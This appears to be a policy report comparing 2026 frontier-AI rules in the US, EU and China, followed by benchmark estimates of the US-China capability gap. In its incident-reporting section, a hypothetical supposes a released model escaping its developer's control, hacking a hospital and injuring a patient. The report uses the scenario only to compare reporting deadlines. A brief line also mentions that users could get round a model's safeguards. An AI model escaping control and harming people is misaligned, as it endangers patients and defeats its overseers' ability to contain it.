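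Neither state approves models before release or sets a safety level they must meet. A developer can comply even if its framework is weak, as long as it publishes the framework and follows it. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed a bill, SB 315, that would require an independent auditor to review whether developers comply with their own policies, and by June it was awaiting the governor's signature, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). States have kept passing AI laws although President Trump threatened in a December 2025 order to challenge such laws in court.

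### A voluntary review before release

On June 2, 2026, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It instructs officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. They may also work with officials to choose those partners.

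A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm. The final order bars using this section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory, test their major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds three possible gaps in the new arrangement: important developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the danger. It also notes a shift from AI safety, meaning making AI behave as people want, to security against attacks. The arrangement would not cover a model that could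 help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

### Is it a licensing system?

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which made it harder to believe that the government's approach was voluntary. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone. Amazon had reportedly shown officials how a user could get round the safeguards. *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to strengthen Fable 5's filters, look for security risks and work with the government on procedures, and that the model returned on July 1. Mythos 5 returned only for some American organisations.

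At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on June 26. Sam Altman announced the restriction as bad news. On July 8, the press reported that the administration had approved a general release, and OpenAI made the model generally available the next day.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because the government decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it. Conner's think tank is liberal, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion. Its author had predicted an involuntary approval system when Trump signed the order, before either company had to hold back a model, which is stronger evidence than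 an explanation made up afterwards.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued in June that a mandatory permit would need a basis in statute, that the order cites none, and that courts would quickly block such a requirement. So OpenAI probably could have legally released GPT-5.6 without permission. But the government could then have used export controls, as it had two weeks earlier. Violating those is a crime, so a company about to spend heavily on a launch has good reason to ask first.

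Two cases in one month are limited evidence of a system, and the government has arguments on its side. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects mainly to the secrecy and to the power it gives one president. Officials completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, only participating companies would know the details. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters in Brussels because an American company could face a European demand for access to a model and an American request not to give it.

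### A new model in both places

Suppose a large American company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It plans to give the model to trusted partners on February 1, 2027, and to release it to the public in Europe and the United States on March 1. It has signed the Code of Practice, and its annual turnover is €20 billion.

| Stage | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations | No federal duty; the company may ask whether the model is "covered" |
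| Before February 1 | Evaluate the model and reduce its risks | If covered, the government may have access for up to 30 days, by agreement |
| By March 1 | Send a safety report to the AI Office; complete the documentation; publish the summary of training data | Publish the report California requires; keep to the published safety frameworks |
| After a serious incident | Report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days | Report to New York within 72 hours and usually to California within 15 days |
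| Maximum penalty | €600 million, and withdrawal from the market | $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million in New York; none for declining federal review |

The federal review can start more than 30 days before a model's public release, because the order counts the 30 days back from the day trusted partners get the model. The government could therefore have the model from January 2, 58 days before the public. In practice, the review may be much shorter. Coleman reports that in August officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, which would leave little time to fix any problems the testers found.

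Suppose that on April 10 the company learns that the released model has escaped its control, hacked into a hospital and injured a patient. The company would have to report to New York by April 13, the AI Office by April 15 and California by April 25. If the injury left the patient in imminent danger of death, California would require a report within 24 hours.

California's law counts loss of control as a reportable incident only when it causes death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a case in which nobody was hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face probably would not have counted. The EU's Code of Practice does not require death or injury for a serious cybersecurity breach to be reportable, although the argument about research before release would still apply to a model in testing.

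The maximum fine in the European Union is several hundred times California's, so a company might treat a Californian fine as a cost of doing business. But a fine is seldom the largest cost. Withdrawing a leading model for a few weeks could lose a company more revenue than either maximum fine, and in 2026 only the US federal government imposed such a withdrawal.

### How the two systems differ

| | European Union | US federal government | California and New York |
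|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A law specific to AI | An executive order and export controls | State laws specific to AI |
| Timing | Duties from training onward; no approval needed | Access before release; controls at any time | Reports at release and after incidents |
| Scope | Many kinds of harm | Mainly hacking | Catastrophic harm |
| Discretion | Limited by the Act, with room to choose when to act | Very wide | Narrow |
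| Openness | Public rules; mostly confidential reports | Secret framework | Public rules and reports |

Europe's rules are stricter on paper, but a developer there chooses its own launch date. It files its documents, releases the model and may hear from the AI Office afterwards. In June 2026, the American government in effect chose the date for OpenAI. Under this approach, the American government acts sooner to prevent a company from releasing a dangerous model before anyone outside has examined it. But the approach depends on officials knowing what to look for, and in Anthropic's case they seem to have learned of the problem from another company after the release.

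The wide discretion has some value because nobody knew in 2024 what Mythos would be able to do, and waiting for a new law would have taken too long. But discretion also lets officials treat companies unequally. The Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when the Commerce Department acted against it, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the decision was about safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to security, including over what a model may output.

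A company can challenge a Commission fine in the EU's courts, which will check the decision against a published law. Companies have much less protection against US export controls, because Congress exempted most decisions under them from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. Executive Order 14409 also creates no rights that a company could enforce.

Secrecy also makes it harder to reassure rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, competitors slow down more easily when each can see what the other is doing. A Chinese official can read the AI Act and the Code of Practice to learn what European regulators require of American companies, but cannot find out what the White House requires, or whether it requires anything. Keeping hacking tests secret is reasonable because a published test might help attackers and would let developers train models to pass it, but these reasons do not apply to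 basic facts such as how long a review lasts and who can refuse a release.

The two systems also draw the line between covered and uncovered models differently. The classified American test measures the feared ability itself, which is better than counting operations. But it can be applied only once a model exists, and outsiders cannot check the result. According to Coleman, the American framework leaves out open-source models, including any that are as dangerous as the closed ones. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The European rule makes more sense because an open-source model cannot be recalled once people have copied it.

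American and European rules may both leave a gap for models that companies use only internally. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, calls undisclosed models an important loophole in American policy, because companies' best models are more capable than those they sell. The EU's exemption for research may leave a similar gap. California does slightly better by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, though the developers provide these summaries themselves.

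### What the new Congress may change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Many members of the new Congress, which meets in January, want stricter rules, but Trump can veto any bill. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects that only a lighter law could survive. Londono works for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would prefer that outcome, but the need for a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto supports his prediction.

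A compromise might resemble the plan OpenAI proposed in 2026, which would write the Californian, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then preempt (override) state rules. It would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Developers would follow one set of rules nationwide, but states, which have regulated AI more than Congress has, would lose the freedom to go further. Even a compromise may fail, since a bipartisan draft in the House drew fierce criticism from both parties in June.

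Other proposals would give the president's new power a legal basis. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. He describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to do parts of this. The Congressional Research Service mentions a bill that would require evaluation of certain models before release.

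The change most likely to come soon is closer congressional oversight, which needs no presidential signature. The party that controls a chamber controls its committees, which can hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Three Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner, were among those who had already demanded answers from the administration in August, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. From January, Democrats can summon the officials who wrote the framework. The White House may still refuse to hand over classified parts, but it will find it harder to keep the basic procedure secret.

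### China's rules

China regulates AI mainly through binding rules for particular kinds of service. Since 2022, companies have had to register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, any recommendation algorithm that could sway public opinion. Rules on deepfakes took effect in January 2023, and rules on generative AI, which include security assessments, took effect that August. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, almost a year before a similar EU requirement took effect. The James Madison Institute describes the result as a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may produce. A company therefore faces a firmer barrier to launching a chatbot in China than it does under the AI Act in Europe.

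China restricts AI services for its own public, but it places fewer limits on research and on the most extreme risks. The 2023 rules exempt AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 covers loss of control of AI and help with making weapons, but it is not legally binding.

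## Whether rivalry has loosened AI rules

China's regulators softened their 2023 rules on generative AI before adopting them. The draft required a licence for every such service and set an accuracy standard that no model could meet. The final version dropped both requirements but kept the content rules, algorithm registration and security assessments. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that governments relax their rules for fear that a rival will get ahead, and that all of them end up less safe. Abiri sees China's changes as a limited case of this and thinks it has gone much further in the United States.

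### Abiri's argument

Abiri attacks a belief he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any danger that oversight could prevent. A government that holds it will try to win first and regulate later. The belief depends on three assumptions:

1. A short burst of speed gives a country a lasting lead.
2. Oversight slows developers enough to matter.
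3. The security that comes from leading outweighs the dangers of fast, lightly regulated development.

Abiri rejects all three, so the situation he describes is not a prisoner's dilemma. A country that regulated alone would lose little and become safer. He thinks governments deregulate because they misjudge their own interests. Companies that want less oversight encourage the mistake, and people tend to assume that a rival's gain must be their loss.

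If Abiri is right, a country can stop deregulating without waiting for a treaty. But if oversight slows developers and leading in AI makes a country safer, governments again face a game in which each needs some assurance about what the other will do.

### Are the three assumptions false?

Abiri cites a public ranking of chatbots as evidence against a lasting lead. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Costs were falling, developers were publishing their models, and researchers took their knowledge with them when they changed jobs. But a short lead is also easy to lose, since a developer that is three months ahead falls behind if a rule delays it by four. Abiri's figures weaken the hope of permanent dominance, but they don't show that a delay would be harmless.

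Abiri's evidence that oversight need not cause delay comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets some firms test new products under supervision in a "sandbox", and those firms got authorisation 40 percent faster than usual. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can do harm, citing American banking law after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

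These cases show that a regulator can speed up a review, but not that a review is faster than no review. A ten-month wait would be very long in AI. Anthropic, for example, had to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 and released Fable 5.2 in November. Abiri's evidence from AI itself is thin. As early data on AI regulation, he cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for growth, but the question was about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies.

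The Chinese record supports both sides. Baidu, a large internet company, had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. Abiri rightly uses the case to show that Chinese companies do not operate without rules, but the case also shows that a check before release can delay a product by months. The process later became faster. Eleven companies had approval within three weeks of the 2023 rules taking effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

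The argument therefore depends mostly on the third assumption. Abiri expects deregulation to make countries more vulnerable first to faked media and cyberattacks, then to biological weapons, and eventually to AI that nobody controls. If capabilities spread within months, a country that races ahead without safeguards soon gives its enemies the same capabilities.

Fast spread also limits what one country's rules can achieve, however. An American duty to test models does nothing about a foreign open-weight model that anyone can download. Screening orders for synthetic DNA helps whoever built the model. Abiri's case for regulating alone is therefore stronger for DNA suppliers and online platforms than for AI developers. (He is also careless in places. He writes that the weights of Llama 3 leaked within days, but Meta published them itself. The leak, in 2023, was of the first LLaMA.)

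The claim that deregulation is mutual has the least support. Abiri acknowledges that outsiders cannot see how Beijing makes its decisions and that his evidence on China is more circumstantial. China trimmed draft rules in 2023 but later added new requirements, including labelling rules in 2025. It seems to be adjusting its controls rather than abandoning them out of fear of the United States.

### American rules and the China argument

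American politicians have often given China as a reason to regulate less, but not every time they opposed or removed a rule:

| Date | Step | Effect on binding duties | China's part in the stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Veto of California's SB 1047 | Stopped new duties | Secondary |
| January 2025 | Repeal of President Biden's AI order | Ended a federal reporting duty | Added afterwards |
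| May 2025 | House vote for a ten-year ban on state AI rules | None; the Senate refused | Central |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Little direct effect | Central |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | None by itself | Important, among others |
| June 2026 | House draft to override some state laws for three years | None so far | American leadership in general |

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investors campaigned against the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules, partly to protect America's lead, while other opponents warned that companies would leave California.

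Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, saying that it judged models by cost and size rather than by how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no general duty of care or compulsory audits. The campaign against SB 1047 probably helped to weaken California's rules. But fear of losing companies to Texas would give a state reason to hesitate over regulation even without competition from China.

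Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, the White House called its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model on the day of the repeal, and a week later David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, cited R1 as proof that Trump was right to revoke the order. Sacks wrote that the order had hamstrung American companies regardless of whether China would do the same.

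DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, cannot have caused the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI, because the Republicans had promised the repeal in their July 2024 platform. They objected that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. A general fear of China may still have played a part, but the change of president explains the timing better.

In May 2025 supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI rules said the United States would lose to China without it. Announcing a hearing that month, Senator Ted Cruz contrasted American innovation with "European-style regulations" and said innovation was the way to beat China. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Republicans were trying again by November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

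In the White House's AI Action Plan, officials who wanted to beat China treated some safeguards as obstacles and others as part of national defence. The plan told agencies to find and repeal rules that hindered AI, and to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend federal money. But it also called for stronger safeguards, including tests of frontier models for national security risks, research into making AI controllable, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

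### Preemption

Trump's order of December 11, 2025 created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Trump wrote that the country was in a race with adversaries. He also objected to the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules and to state laws that he said would force bias into models, and neither objection depends on a foreign rival.

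The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has repeatedly pointed out that an executive order cannot repeal a state law. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, proposed a statement that federal rules override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

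The clearest case of loosening by then was in Colorado. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI Act, which covered discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, with a law based on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the old law, though no court had ruled. But Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the old law in 2024, and the state had already postponed it once, so federal pressure may have sped up a retreat that had already begun.

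The House draft of June 2026, from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is harder to classify. For three years, it would override state laws on the development of AI models, but not laws on their use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would end California's requirement to publish summaries of training data and move the states' frontier safety rules into federal law.

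The draft would also make large developers publish safety frameworks. Companies could face heavier fines than before, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The main loss would be states' freedom to set stricter rules. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor for state rules into a ceiling. Obernolte and Trahan said they wanted the United States to lead the world in AI and set its standards, a milder argument than the need to beat China.

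In July, the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026) describes in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* as drawn from the June draft. Its requirements vary with the size of the developer and include independent audits, incident reports and risk management, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would bar states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In November, Trahan proposed that state laws more protective than the federal one should stand, Broadband Breakfast reports.

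Over eighteen months, federal proposals to preempt state AI rules narrowed from a ten-year ban on nearly all of them to three topics, with a proposed exception for stricter state laws, even though the rivalry with China had not eased. States also kept adopting AI measures, about 100 of them across 38 states in 2025, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures.

Frontier developers in the United States had more binding duties in December 2026 than when Trump took office. They no longer had to report to the federal government under Biden's order, but California required them to publish frameworks and report incidents, and the federal government had shown that it could force a model off the market. Appeals to competition with China have helped keep Congress from passing a strong national law, but they have been much less successful at removing existing state rules.

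### Europe's postponement

Europe's debate over loosening its rules is mostly about competitiveness. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the European Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in innovation. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. A year later he called for a pause in the next stage of the AI Act, which sets duties for high-risk systems.

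The Commission proposed amending the EU's AI Act on November 19, 2025, in the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament approved the Omnibus in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. White & Case reports that it took effect on July 27, six days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start. It postponed those duties by 16 months, to December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to August 2028. Parliament said in its press release that the postponement was meant to prevent legal uncertainty.

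For machinery, the change goes beyond a delay. The AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply to it directly (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Commission can instead write safety requirements for AI under the separate law on machinery. As an example of the risk, the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani describe a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person (*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, 2026). The Commission has until August 2028 to move the safeguards into machinery law. Manufacturers can follow technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

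The Omnibus also tightened some rules. It amended the AI Act to ban "nudifier" tools and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers also cut the grace period for marking generated content from six months to three, giving makers of AI systems already on sale until December 2, 2026 to comply.

The Omnibus gave relief to companies that sell or use AI in hiring, medicine and manufacturing. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them. If European lawmakers had mainly feared losing a race for the most capable models, they would have been expected to delay those duties. The relief is consistent with a race to adopt AI, but also with just wanting to reduce industry's costs.

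### Standards, lobbying and trade pressure

Late standards explain much of the delay. Companies normally show that a high-risk system complies by following harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from the European standards bodies, but these were not ready. The law firm Cooley calls this the main reason for moving the deadline for stand-alone systems, and CMS, another firm, also cites late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. According to Pinsent Masons, the delay was meant to give policymakers time to finish the standards, tools and guidelines.

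The Commission's first proposal supports this explanation. It would have started the duties soon after the standards became available, and by the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. If the Commission had been using the standards as an excuse to delay, it would have had little reason to offer an earlier start. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which gave companies certainty but meant the duties could not start sooner.

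The late standards do not explain why machinery got an exemption or why the Commission changed its mind. In July 2025, when the standards were already late, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. They argued that the rules made it harder for European industry to use AI at the scale needed to compete globally. The Commission publicly refused, then proposed a delay four months later.

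This sequence suggests that lobbying mattered, though the standards bodies also fell further behind in those months. Industry did not get everything it wanted. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies found the wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far. Raposo, a critic who considers the AI Act excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

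There is less evidence that American trade pressure caused the postponement. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned Europeans against excessive regulation of AI. On the same day, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for AI, officially because it saw no prospect of agreement. In November, days after the Commission had proposed the Omnibus, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on steel and aluminium to changes in Europe's digital rules. His demand came too late to explain the proposal, although the US government had been complaining for months. American negotiators also cared more about the EU's rules for large online platforms than about its AI rules. The obligations for general-purpose models, which are the AI rules that burden American developers most, remained in place.

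The effects of rivalry and lobbying are hard to separate because companies use the rivalry as an argument when they lobby. In March 2025 Google asked the White House to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI warned that such laws could weaken the country's economy and security. Abiri also found the argument in notes that Mark Zuckerberg prepared for a Senate hearing in 2018, which included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Zuckerberg was defending a social network, so a company's appeal to the rivalry is little evidence of whether its request would help the country. Officials may still believe the argument, in which case the rivalry makes the lobbying more effective.

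### The Brussels effect

Competition for markets can also spread strict rules. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012. A company that has to follow EU rules in Europe will follow them everywhere if a separate European version would cost it more.

For frontier models, the Brussels effect should be strong for testing and security and weak for labels and banned uses. A developer trains a model once and sells it in many countries, so if it tests the model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the AI Office, users in Ohio benefit too, at almost no extra expense. Better protection against theft of the weights also works worldwide. But a developer can easily show a notice, or switch off a feature, only for users in Europe.

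Events so far partly support this. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but withdrew the threat within days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon later signed the Code of Practice, and the safety frameworks it requires cover models they sell around the world. But OpenAI and Anthropic had published frameworks in 2023, before the Act became law, so their signatures do not show how much the EU changed their behaviour. It would be better evidence if a company added an evaluation for the AI Office and then used it for every market.

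Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. Meta did this in 2024 with Llama models that handled images, blaming unpredictable European regulation. A developer can also launch in the United States first and leave the work required by EU rules until later, so American users get the model before the extra checks are done. The EU has little power over a developer that earns nothing there, such as a Chinese company that gives its models away.

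Other governments have borrowed from the EU's AI Act. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places special duties on "high-impact" systems, a category close to the EU's high-risk one. Colorado's 2024 law had a similar category, but the state has since replaced the law. The Brussels effect has limited the consequences of American deregulation for companies that sell in both the United States and the EU, but it has not stopped American legislators from moving away from the EU's approach.

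### Does regulation explain Europe's lag?

Draghi blamed Europe's lag on scarce capital, expensive energy and a divided market, as well as on complex and inconsistent rules, including the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. People who want looser rules often cite his report as proof that regulation put Europe behind, but his main proposal was up to €800 billion of extra investment a year.

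Bradford puts much less weight on regulation. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), which Abiri summarises, she accepts that digital rules impose real costs, especially on smaller firms, but she attributes the gap mainly to shallow and fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. Entrepreneurs who cannot raise a second round of funding, or who would be ruined if their company failed, have a reason to move to California whatever the privacy rules are.

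The drawbacks she concedes can be large. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and that the rate at which new ones appeared fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been of little value or have misused personal data, but so large a fall is hard to dismiss. The finding supports Draghi's complaint about small companies more than the claim that regulation kept Europe from producing a frontier AI developer.

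The timing and the experience of other countries support Bradford on that second claim. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, when American developers were already far ahead, so it cannot have caused the original gap. Canada and Japan have neither the AI Act nor the GDPR, yet they also lack frontier developers on the American or Chinese scale. Strict rules could still make it harder for Europe to catch up, especially if investors expect more of them. But postponing the deadline for hiring software does not provide the chips, electricity and billions of euros that a European company needs to train a frontier model.

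## Measurements of the gap between the United States, China and Europe

The best Chinese AI models were probably six to nine months behind the best American ones in late 2026, and European models were further back. The gap with China had looked much smaller in July, when the Beijing startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day. Less than five months later, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places in Artificial Analysis's ranking. This change was partly real and partly a result of how people measure the gap.

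### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks. Any single benchmark is a poor guide to general ability, because models may be unusually good at that kind of task or may soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research institute, therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an independent analyst's essay, explains the method, which comes from the theory of exams. A model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability θ (theta), the benchmark's difficulty b, and a slope a, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. In its usual form the relationship is

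score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. Epoch AI fits θ, a and b to all the known scores at once, so a model does not have to take every test. On the resulting scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

The formula also shows why a gap in percent can mislead: the same gap in capability produces different gaps in score, depending on the benchmark's difficulty. With a slope of 0.1, models at 150 and 157 points would score 50 and 67 percent on a benchmark of difficulty 150, but 95 and 98 percent on one of difficulty 120.

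Several of the best-known reports of a narrow gap use percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put China's shortfall at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Converting these percentages into months requires knowing how hard the tests were.

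### From points to months

GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174 points in November 2026. Epoch AI found that the top score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. At that pace, a gap of 7 points is half a year's progress, or six months:

7 / 14 × 12 = 6.

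Another way to measure the gap is to look up when an American model first passed the same score. The two methods give these results for one European and two Chinese models, each compared with a leading American model of the time:

| Model | Released | Score | American model | Gap in points | Months at 14 points a year | Months since an American model passed that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
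| Mistral Medium 3 (France) | May 2025 | 134.9 | o3, 146.8 | 11.9 | 10 | 8 |
| Qwen3-Max (China) | September 2025 | 145.3 | GPT-5, 150.0 | 4.7 | 4 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 (China) | July 2026 | 155.5 | Claude Fable 5, 160 | 4.5 | 4 | 4 |

The 2025 scores come from Epoch AI. Kimi K3's score, which scaling01 calculated from early test results, could plausibly be anywhere from 154 to 158. The European figure shows only where Europe stood in spring 2025, because Mistral has released newer models since.

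Kimi K3 is 18.5 points behind Fable 5.2, or 16 months at 14 points a year. But an American model had passed Kimi K3's score only eight months before Fable 5.2 came out. The two methods give different results because American progress sped up. The top score rose by 20 points in the year to November 2026, and at that pace a 7-point gap equals about four months of progress.

Eight months is the better estimate because it requires no assumption about the pace of progress. It may be slightly too high, since a newer Chinese model such as MiniMax-M4 could score above Kimi K3. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a similar figure of up to nine months. These estimates are close to the historical average. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

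### Why estimates disagree

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026 (CAISI, 2026). This is close to Epoch's average, which makes a political motive less likely. Sceptics might suspect one because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the controls on selling chips to China.

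The choice of tests greatly affects the measured gap, even for a single model. On Artificial Analysis's index, American models had reached Kimi K3's level only 1.2 to 1.6 months earlier, by scaling01's calculation, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's scale. Artificial Analysis gave more than half the weight to short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out a series of actions. These were among Kimi K3's strengths.

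Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks it chose. The model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. None of the 35 tested hacking or biology. Moonshot also left out FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old.

Developers can also tune a model to popular tests, which raises its scores more than its usefulness. Critics accused Moonshot of this, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Moonshot acknowledged a "noticeable gap in user experience" between Kimi K3 and the best American models. Developers outside China also tune models to tests, but a company trying to prove it has caught up has a particular reason to do so.

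In October, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index that gives 60 percent of the weight to unpublished questions, which are harder to train for. The American lead over China had been 4 points in January. According to Huxiu, it was 12 points in the autumn and 18 by December 8. The new questions may explain much of the first increase, but they do not explain the second, when the best American score rose by 7 points in little more than a month and the best Chinese score rose by 1.

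Public scores leave out models that companies have built but not released. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, but the public got nothing comparable until Fable 5 in June. A comparison of only public models in May would therefore have underestimated the American lead by about three months. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but scaling01 thinks American developers test more thoroughly before release, which could add a month to the true gap.

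Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic has repeatedly traced large-scale attempts to distil its models to Chinese developers. Outsiders don't know how much distillation has helped these developers. A developer that depends on it can follow closely behind the leader but will struggle to overtake, and will fall back if the leader cuts off access. Huxiu lists American measures against distillation among the reasons for China's difficulties this autumn.

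American developers also learn from Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, a startup in San Francisco, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model.

### Compute, money and people

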